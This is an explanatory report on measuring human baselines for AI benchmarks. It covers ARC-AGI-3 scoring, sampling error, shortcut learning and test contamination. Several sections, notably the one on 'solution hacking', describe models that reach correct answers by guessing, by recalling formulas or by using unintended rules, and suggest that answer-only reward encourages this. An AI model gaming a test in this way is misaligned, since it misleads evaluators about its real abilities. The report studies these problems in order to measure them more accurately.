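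Finishing a whole game is a demanding standard, and many people came close. In the game bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. People also gave up early. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and because only $5 was at stake, a player who was stuck had good reason to try another game.

### How action counts become a score

ARC Prize compares a system's action count with a human baseline for each level. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed it to the result of the median player among those who finished the level, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If an even number of players finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, according to its scoring documentation.

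ARC Prize gave luck as the reason. On at least one level, players had to choose early on without enough information to tell which option was shorter. A player who guessed well could set a baseline that later players could not match by reasoning, while a median depends less on one lucky run.

The median still leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a level. Five finish it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and five give up. The baseline is 40. A system that finishes in 39 actions beats three of the finishers and all five who gave up, or eight people out of ten. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, so on many of those levels it outperformed more than half of the people who tried. Leaving out the failures makes the baseline harder to beat, but it also makes people as a group look more capable than they were.

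In full, the score for a level with baseline *h* that a system finishes in *a* actions is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A system reaches the cap of 115% when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and gains nothing by being faster still. (The equation printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text around it and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

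Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the system finishes the first *k*, its score for the game is the smaller of

(1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *k* × *S*ₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

and

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*).

The second expression stops a system from using extra credit on early levels to make up for a level it never finished. The total score is the average over all games. ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115% when it changed the baseline, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%.

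An invented run on a six-level game shows what these choices can do:

| Level and weight | System's actions | Second-best player | Score with old rules | Median finisher | Score with new rules |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 69% | 15 | 115% |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 64% | 30 | 115% |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 64% | 40 | 115% |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 25% | 45 | 56% |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 64% | 60 | 115% |
| 6 | Not finished | 50 | 0% | 75 | 0% |
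| **Whole game** | | | **39%** | | **71%** |

The system made the same moves in both cases, but it looks mediocre on every level compared with the second-best player and is ahead of the median finisher on four of the five levels it completed. Under either set of rules, it misses 29 points because it did not finish the last level.

ARC Prize reported that the actual change raised scores by only about half a point for both people and AI systems. The best AI systems scored below 1% at the time, so they had little to gain. The two baselines are identical when only two or three people finish a level, as happened on the final level of five public games. In bp35, the slower of two finishers sets the baseline for the ninth level, which is worth 20% of the game, so one person's detour could noticeably change a system's score there.

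Ten people played ar25. Five finished all eight levels, and the others finished seven, six, six, five and none. Under the same formula, their average score would have been at most 74%, even with no credit lost for inefficient play. The corresponding maximum for ft09 is 46%. The forum user momom2 estimated from graphs that people would average between 40% and 80% overall, which is rough but consistent with these two games. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 represents finishing every level at the pace of the median finisher, which few if any of the people tested would have done across all the games.

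momom2 objects that this design guarantees a high human score while punishing any system that falls short. *ARC-AGI-3* defends the squaring as a way to separate efficient play from trying things at random, since a system with twice the baseline's actions would otherwise keep half the credit. The objection is a good one for low scores. A system that finished every level with ten times the baseline's actions would score 1%, the same as one that understood almost nothing but got through a few early levels quickly. It matters less for a system near or above the baseline, because squaring a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

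Scores in the middle are the hardest to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports on an agent that finished 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those levels, but its total score was 59.4%. Players have to take the levels in order, so the 40 levels it missed were the last ones in their games and carried the most weight.

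### Time, tools and the form of the test

Two people of equal ability can get different scores if one has more time or a sharper image. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for benchmarks that ask questions about images. It first reviewed 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks. About half gave no human result, and another 28% gave one without saying how many people it came from. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution.

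Kang and colleagues then tested 153 people on 960 items from ten of these benchmarks. In some trials the image disappeared after 80 milliseconds, and in others people could look for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the image or only after it. With two answer options per item, online participants got 67% right when they saw the image briefly and the question afterwards, and 81% right when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat people in the first condition and only 6 in the second.

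They recommend the second condition as the standard, since models usually receive the question and the full image together. Scores under that condition can still understate what people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people got 61% right at best, whereas the benchmark's own paper reports 99%. Kang and colleagues showed the images at a fixed size, without zooming, and suspect that some details were too small to see. If so, a model that outscores people on those items does so partly because of how the images were displayed.

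The number of answer options also affected human accuracy. When the researchers restored the original two to five options on 192 items, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, partly because guessing was less likely to succeed. A comparison would be badly skewed if people had answered the version with fewer options and models the version with more.

People and models face different conditions on the ARC tests as well. A person sees coloured shapes, while a model usually gets the same grid as numbers. ARC Prize notes that its human testers for ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad or code interpreter, whereas models can keep written notes and, in some harnesses, write and run programs. However, people have years of experience looking at moving objects. Nobody can make the conditions identical, and identical conditions might not be fair. Anyone making a claim about the score should at least state which tools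 each side had.

### Sampling error on both sides

Even a well-designed comparison involves chance. For a system that gets 85 of 100 randomly chosen items right, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. If the human average is 80% and is treated as exact, the system leads by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The human score also has error. Suppose the 80% is the average of ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its standard error is 15/√10, or 4.7 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 4.7²), or 5.9 points. The 95% interval for the system's lead runs from about −7 to +17 points. Testing 100 people instead of ten narrows it to between −3 and +13. Testing more people can't narrow it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 items.

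When people and the system answer the same items, researchers can estimate the difference between their scores more precisely by comparing them item by item. A sample that happens to be easy raises both scores, so some of the error cancels out in the difference. Repeated runs of the system help show how much its score varies by chance, but they are not a substitute for testing on more items.

None of these calculations accounts for an unrepresentative sample. The crowd-workers in *H-ARC* attempted 400 puzzles, and the standard error from the choice of puzzles is only about 1 point. *H-ARC* also gives a range to allow for people who dropped out, and that range is 13 points wide. The two testers who scored 97% and 98% were not a random sample of any population, so no formula can use their scores to estimate how other people would have done.

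### Choosing the people and reporting the results

Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. That sample would suit claims about people in general but would be a poor baseline for claims about specialist work, which most adults have never done.

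*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, instead uses 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields. They were paid to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a higher standard than an average expert's performance. When two experts attempt a task, an equally good AI system has only a one-in-three chance of beating them both, so it would fall short of the baseline on about two tasks out of three.

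Readers can make such adjustments only if testers report what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, though many of its recommendations would apply to any benchmark. It says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Developers should also give the human results with a measure of uncertainty and explain any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. They should state how much time participants had, what resources they could use, how the testers motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

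McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, for several common problems with human baselines. Some researchers report that a model is "above human average" without defining which humans. Many baselines come from samples too small to give a stable estimate, which researchers could avoid by calculating the required sample size in advance. Testers sometimes save money by giving people a shorter test, so the human and AI scores no longer cover the same items.

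Pay is another old concern. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Tedeschi and colleagues on the language benchmark SuperGLUE for the point that incentives can substantially affect how well people do. If participants have little reason to try, the baseline will be too low and a model will seem more capable than it is. That would lead to excessive caution if the test measures dangerous capabilities, or to announcing too early that AI has overtaken people if it measures reasoning.

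By these standards, the ARC-AGI-3 study is unusually well documented. ARC Prize describes the recruitment, pay, time limits and instructions, and it released step-by-step recordings of all 342 plays of the public games. Anyone can use the recordings to calculate how an average player would have scored, with a margin of error. That score would be a more useful baseline for AI systems than "100%".

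## Shortcuts that earn the right answer

Even a carefully measured human baseline is little help if a system can beat it with a shortcut. A shortcut could produce almost the whole score on some tests, but it explains only a small part of the score on others.

### Why training finds shortcuts

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal values to make fewer errors on a set of training examples. Any pattern that predicts the right answers will reduce errors, whether or not a person would think it relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the shapes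 appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures. The network could have classified them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would go by shape, but the other two rules fitted equally well. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have revealed which rule the network had learned, because all three give the same answers on them.

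Benchmark builders often make shortcuts possible by accident. They collect a large set of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so any stray pattern in one is also in the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Collecting more data of the same kind does not usually remove such patterns.

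Animals use shortcuts too. Rats in one maze experiment were smelling the paint when they seemed to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a simpler one would do, and Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machines. If a shortcut adequately explains a result, researchers should not credit the system with a high-level ability. A shortcut that could earn only 60% does not adequately explain a score of 90%.

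Researchers can estimate how high a model could score through shortcuts by withholding the information it would need to solve the task as intended. For instance, they have had a model answer questions about a film without showing it the film. If the score stays high, the questions must contain clues to the answers.

Most of these examples involve networks trained for a single task. Today's language models learn from far more varied material, but they can still find a shortcut while working on a test item, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it sorted colour codes to solve a grid puzzle.

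### RAVEN: the options gave the answer away

RAVEN, a benchmark from 2019, imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning. Each item is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight options. Solvers are meant to work out the rules that hold along the rows, such as shapes getting larger from left to right. People averaged 84%, and a neural network called CoPINet soon scored 91%.

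The fault was in the wrong options. The program that generated the items made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a medium-sized black triangle. Of the seven wrong options, two might have a different shape, two a different size and three a different colour. Then six of the eight options are triangles, six are medium-sized and five are black. Only the right answer combines the most common shape, size and colour, so a solver can pick it out without looking at the grid.

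Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* by training CoPINet on the options alone. They also built a corrected version of the test, I-RAVEN, which starts with the right answer and changes one attribute to make a second option. It then changes another attribute in both to get four options, and a third attribute in all four to get eight. In the example above, half of the options would be triangles, half would be medium-sized and half would be black, so counting attributes would not help.

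| | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoPINet, with the grid and the options | 91% | 46% |
| CoPINet, with the options only | 94% | 14% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% |

On RAVEN, the network did slightly better without the grid than with it, so its score above the human baseline was no evidence that it could reason about the grid. On I-RAVEN, it scored well above chance only when it could see the grid, so it could learn something about the rules once the shortcut was removed. But it scored 46%, far below the 84% that people scored on the original items.

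People may not have noticed the pattern in the options, and few would have had a reason to look for one. A network that trains on tens of thousands of items will learn it even if nobody is looking for it. Before publishing *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell tested programs that beat human accuracy on RAVEN, using several variations on each concept. They found evidence that the programs had not learned the concepts in a way that carried over to new variations.

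### Winograd schemas: word associations

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Its designers tried to rule out shortcuts by writing the sentences in pairs that differ by one word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right only half the time.

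*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 a system trained on similar sentences scored 90%, compared with about 95% for people. Some sentences contained clues despite the test's design. Texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a system can link "repaired" to "roof" without using the information about the storm. Researchers found that such simple associations revealed the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%.

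A system that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these associations cannot explain a score of 90%. The sentences also contained less obvious clues. Ananya describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences so that they no longer made sense. The language model RoBERTa still got at least 60% of them right, when guessing would give 50%. Scores also dropped considerably when Elazar and colleagues used stricter scoring and corrected for clues and training on similar items.

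Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the original test, conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show an ability to reason with common sense. Their conclusion seems right about the systems of 2019, though the known word associations alone would not have established it.

### The rules behind correct ConceptARC answers

ARC-style puzzles have no answer options, so researchers can't repeat the RAVEN check. Beger and colleagues instead asked solvers of ConceptARC puzzles to explain the rule they used. ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as inside versus outside or top versus bottom, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. Any one puzzle may allow a shortcut, but the same shortcut is unlikely to work on most puzzles about a concept.

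*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that people solved 91% of the tasks within three tries and GPT-4 solved 33%. The researchers also tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, on some very simple puzzles. It sometimes described the right output grid after stating a wrong rule, and they counted those answers as correct.

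Beger and colleagues studied such cases systematically. They gave the 480 tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, allowing one try per task and requiring both an output grid and a rule in words. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose 415 online participants had seen the puzzles as pictures. People got 73% right on their first try. When the models received the grids as numbers, o3 scored 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. Letting the models write and run Python code barely changed o3's score and lowered the other two scores by about 5 points.

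The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's authors had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but uses something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit all the demonstrations. One puzzle, in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, produced all three:

| Model | Its rule, in brief | Classification |
|---|---|---|
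| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour code, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape that has the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule worked on the demonstrations only because of the sizes and colour codes the shapes happened to have, and it gave the wrong grid for the test input.

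The next table shows the results for text input when the models could use Python. The rule columns cover correct grids only.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
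| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Without Python, o3 scored 77%, and 32% of its correct grids came with such a rule.

Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. Others replaced a concept with something easier to compute. In a puzzle about removing stray cells from an object, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its four neighbours, without identifying the object. In a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works as long as the shapes on top hide enough of the bottom one. Puzzles about stacks produced the most shortcuts. Of the rules models found there that fitted the demonstrations, 71% were unintended, compared with about 30% across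 all concepts.

The models also lost points by using shortcuts. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations equally well. Harder puzzles may explain part of the difference, since they could lead to more unintended rules and more errors. Even so, a correct grid is better evidence of the intended rule than it would be if shortcuts always worked.

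### How firm the gap with people is

Among the human rules for correct grids, 18.8% were missing or too unclear to classify. The human share of unintended and incorrect rules could therefore be anywhere from 7.3%, if all of those were intended rules, to 26.1%, if none were. o3's share was 27.2%, so the gap could be from 1 to 20 points. In the setting without Python, it could be from 5 to 24 points.

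The lower end is unlikely, because it would require every person who wrote something vague, or nothing, to have solved the puzzle with an unintended or incorrect rule. If the unclassified rules resembled the others, the human share would be 8.9%. If half of the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 16.7%, and the gap would still be more than 10 points for o3 and Gemini. Claude's share is 18.6%, so its difference from people is much less certain.

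In the same data, o3 with Python got both the grid and the rule right on 55% of all tasks (0.756 × 0.727). People did so on between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted. So o3 probably got both right less often than people did, even though it got the grid right slightly more often.

The 2023 study may have made the human rules look better than they would in the general population. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 of their 482 initial participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, and another 12 for failing very simple puzzles. They had good reason, because participants could save time by pretending to fail. But people who explain themselves badly might also use less tidy rules.

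People saw coloured shapes rather than number codes, so they couldn't have used a rule about the codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they received the grids as numbers, but nobody had tested this. When o3 received the puzzles as images, however, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This suggests the number codes are not the whole explanation, although o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers. In a separate trial, a later model scored lower when the researchers swapped the number codes for symbols.

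Classifying the rules takes judgement. Four people who independently labelled the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time. A model also might not have used its stated rule to produce the grid, but for each model, the rule at least matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers could check.

A model that states an unintended rule once may still be able to find the intended one. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rules were classified the same way in all three runs on only about 55% of them. o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of tasks in the single run with text and Python at medium effort, and for 86% in at least one of its four text settings. The study shows that o3 used shortcuts more than people did, but it is weaker evidence that o3 lacked the concepts. All three models are from 2025, and today's are much stronger.

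### When accuracy understates what a model has grasped

With images, the scores were misleading in the other direction:

| Model, with images and Python | Stated the intended rule | Gave the correct grid |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

Gemini's score of 5.8% understates how many puzzles it understood, since it described about four times as many correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, probably because it could not use image-processing software to read them.

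A low score on images is therefore weak evidence that a model can't form the right abstraction. It is still good evidence that the model can't complete the task, which may be all that matters to someone who needs the correct grid. People may also have done better than their 73% suggests. The 2023 study did not collect rules for failed tasks, and Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors were near misses by people who had obviously understood the concept.

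### Solution hacking in science and mathematics

Models can also take shortcuts on problems that take an expert hours to solve, because a short answer is often easier to guess and check than to derive. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They define a hack as a solution that reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. A solution that differs from the official one is not a hack if experts would accept its method and its reasoning establishes the answer.

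One problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The intended solution derives the shape from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck, then stated from memory that such a rope forms a parabola and added a two-line justification. Another problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. A model tried thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fitted, and stopped without checking the carbonate or the nitrate. Both correct answers earned full credit.

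The study covers eleven models and 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three AI models decided by majority vote whether each solution used a shortcut. The judges were given the problem and the solution but not the official answer. No model judged its own work, so when a solution came from one of the three judges, the other two both had to agree that it used a shortcut.

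The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition covers only correct ones, so they don't show how far shortcuts raise scores. They also partly reflect which models the researchers included. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates still increased with difficulty, but by less, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

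Ren and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to take these shortcuts. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers and reward them only when the final answer is right. A model then gets more reward for guessing and checking than for giving up, and no more for a derivation than for a lucky guess. The researchers have not tested this explanation. In their comparison of successive versions, newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones. Claude Opus models followed the same pattern until version 4.8, which took shortcuts at a rate of 35%, compared with 20% for version 4.7.

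### Counting only the derived answers

To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy, or DAA. For a test with *N* problems,

DAA = (1/*N*) × Σ *C*ᵢ(1 − *H*ᵢ).

Here *C*ᵢ is 1 if the answer to problem *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, and *H*ᵢ is 1 if the panel flags the solution as a hack and 0 otherwise. A solution counts only if it is correct and not flagged. If a model gets 48 of 100 problems right and the panel flags 10 of those 48 solutions, its accuracy is 48% and its DAA is 38%. The share of the original score lost is (accuracy − DAA) / accuracy, or 21% here. Across the eleven models, this share ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44% for GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model.

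The adjustment changes the ranking of some strong models:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the three and the lowest DAA. But each model answered only about 320 problems, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, as large as most of the differences. Gemini also had an advantage as one of the three judges, because it was flagged only if both of the others agreed, whereas any two of the three could flag GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3. The results show that a ranking can depend on how the models obtained their answers, but they don't establish which of these three models reasons best.

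### What happened when researchers forbade shortcuts

If a model takes a shortcut only because it is quicker, it should be able to derive the answer when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition and HLE problems. They compared an ordinary prompt with four that discouraged shortcuts. All four allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest required the model to name its method first and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. A milder one, called the guardrail prompt, allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

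| | Ordinary prompt | Guardrail prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Solutions flagged | 22.3% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| DAA | 34.7% | 35.1% | 31.3% |
| Model declined to answer | 0% | 13.1% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that DAA would have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had previously hacked. It stayed almost flat, so they conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected real ability.

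The results from the strictest prompt support this only in part. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, 4.8 from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers the panel would have accepted, so the prompt also suppressed a fair amount of good work. The guardrail prompt gives cleaner evidence because it removed about 2 points of flagged correct answers while DAA barely changed.

The results for competition problems were different. In mathematics, DAA rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required the model to prove that no other answer was possible. In chemistry, the guardrail prompt raised it from 52.4% to 64.3%, though with only 42 solutions. The models seem to have been able to derive some of these answers but didn't do so until the instructions required it. The ordinary prompt asked for full reasoning but did not say that a guess would earn no credit.

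Another weakness of the experiment is that the researchers based the prompts and the judges' instructions on the same expert labels. A model that follows such a prompt may write solutions that look more like derivations to the judges, even if it found the answer in the same way as before. Some of the fall in flagged solutions could therefore come from better presentation.

### How reliable the judges are

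To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts considered hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of those they considered clean. Because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, the researchers treat all their reported rates as lower bounds.

A panel with these error rates can overcount or undercount hacks, depending on how common they are. If 50 of 100 solutions are hacks, it would catch about 31 and wrongly flag about 8 others, for a total of 39, which is too low. If only 10 are hacks, it would catch 6 and wrongly flag 15, for a total of 21, about twice the true number. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 30% of solutions are hacks. GPT-5.5's figure of 21% could therefore be an overestimate.

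The true error rates probably differ from these. The researchers deliberately included extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so the sample probably contains more borderline cases than usual. False alarms must also be much rarer on textbook problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. When Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier judge's results for how they had chosen the sample, their estimates rose, in mathematics from 31% to about 37%. Shortcuts may well be more common overall than in the panel's figures. But these checks combine right and wrong answers, and DAA depends on errors about the right ones.

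The expert labels are also uncertain. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. An expert has to decide what a problem was meant to test, and the problem may not make that clear.

### When searching is a legitimate method

That decision can be difficult, as in the paper's main example from mathematics. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model calculated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, on the assumption that the primes were close to it. It then tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended reasoning and checked only that its candidate matched the product.

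A smaller version of the problem makes this verdict look doubtful. Someone asked to find two consecutive primes whose product is 899 might take the square root, which is just under 30, and try 29 and 31. Since 29 × 31 = 899 and every whole number has only one prime factorisation, no other pair can be right. For the same reason, matching the product proves the answer for the six primes. Under the paper's own criteria, testing candidates is acceptable when it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. The check was conclusive here, and estimating the size of the primes first is a sensible use of number theory.

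The elastic rope is a better example of a hack, because remembering a formula does not show that it is correct. The thallium salt is an intermediate case. Checking the metal content did in effect rule out the two named alternatives to the sulphate, since their metal percentages differ from 81%, but the model never calculated those percentages.

Reclassifying searches would not change the overall result much. Numerical search and enumeration make up about 16% of the flagged solutions in mathematics, 2% in physics and 6% in chemistry. Guessed formulas and guessed answers are far more common. Reclassifying searches could still matter for individual benchmarks, especially those where a short search is enough to find the answer.

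Ren and colleagues did not ask people to solve the same problems. Students and competition contestants also remember formulas, extend patterns from a few cases and work backwards from likely answers. To compare a model's DAA with a human baseline, researchers would first have to collect written solutions from people and have the same judges examine them. Deducting flagged answers only from the model's score would make people look better than they are.

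## Familiarity with the test, and what new or altered items show

A model that recalls the shape of a hanging elastic rope has probably met that problem in training, and it may have met the test itself there too. Training can prepare a system for a test by including the actual items, by including many items of the same kind, or by teaching it the format, such as the digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles. These kinds of familiarity raise scores in different ways and call for different checks:

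| What the training data included | How it raises the score | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own items | The system can recall answers | Search the data for matching text, or compare old items with new ones |
| Many items of the same kind | The system learns which rules and methods tend to work | Search the data by meaning, or give the system another test of the same ability |
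| The format | The system reads the items more easily and knows what answers look like | Change the format but keep the problem |

Contamination is the presence of test items, or material very close to them, in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the items and can solve a share *p* of the rest, it scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. A model that can solve half of unfamiliar items would score 50% on a new test of the same difficulty, but 65% on a test if it had memorised 30% of the items, which would put it above a human baseline of 60%.

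### Copies, rewordings and practice

Outsiders can rarely search for contamination, because most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of the text from the model's main training stage and everything from the later stages. They found about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, copied word for word in that data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

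They also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. A program picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Developers usually filter their data by looking for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The MBPP result may be less serious than it sounds, because the exercises include common tasks such as flattening a nested list, which anyone who learns Python from ordinary code will come across.

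The researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves to measure the effect on scores. One benchmark they used, MuSR, consists of reasoning problems told as short stories, such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark and training material | Score before | Half with copies | Other half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% |
| MuSR, rewritten copies | 66% | 86–88% | 86–88% |
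| MBPP, exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | 46% | 55% | 54% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP items helped almost only on those items, which suggests recall. On MuSR, the model improved just as much on items it had never seen, so it had learned how to solve MuSR problems in general. The training answers included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

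It is less clear whether this kind of practice builds a broader ability. After training on MuSR, the model still scored about 28% on another set of detective stories, where guessing would give 24%. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains that do not extend beyond a benchmark "shallow generalisation", but they acknowledge that those stories may have been too hard for the model to show any progress. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises, however, raised the score on another Python test from 55% to 67%.

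In a more realistic experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR problems. On MuSR items with no rewritten versions in the training examples, three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher than they did after ordinary training. Each rewritten item had four versions in the 10,000 examples, which matches the rate the researchers estimated from Olmo's data. However, the 500 problems made up 5% of the examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. Developers who deliberately train on a benchmark's style could easily exceed that share, while accidental contamination might be much lower.

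### A model that knew ARC's colours

Keeping test items secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on public items of the same kind. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they noticed that its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would match both digits only one time in 90.

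This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that the training raised its score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether developers intended it. They argue that today's reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from their training data, so a model with enough practice on the public puzzles can do well on hidden ones that resemble them.

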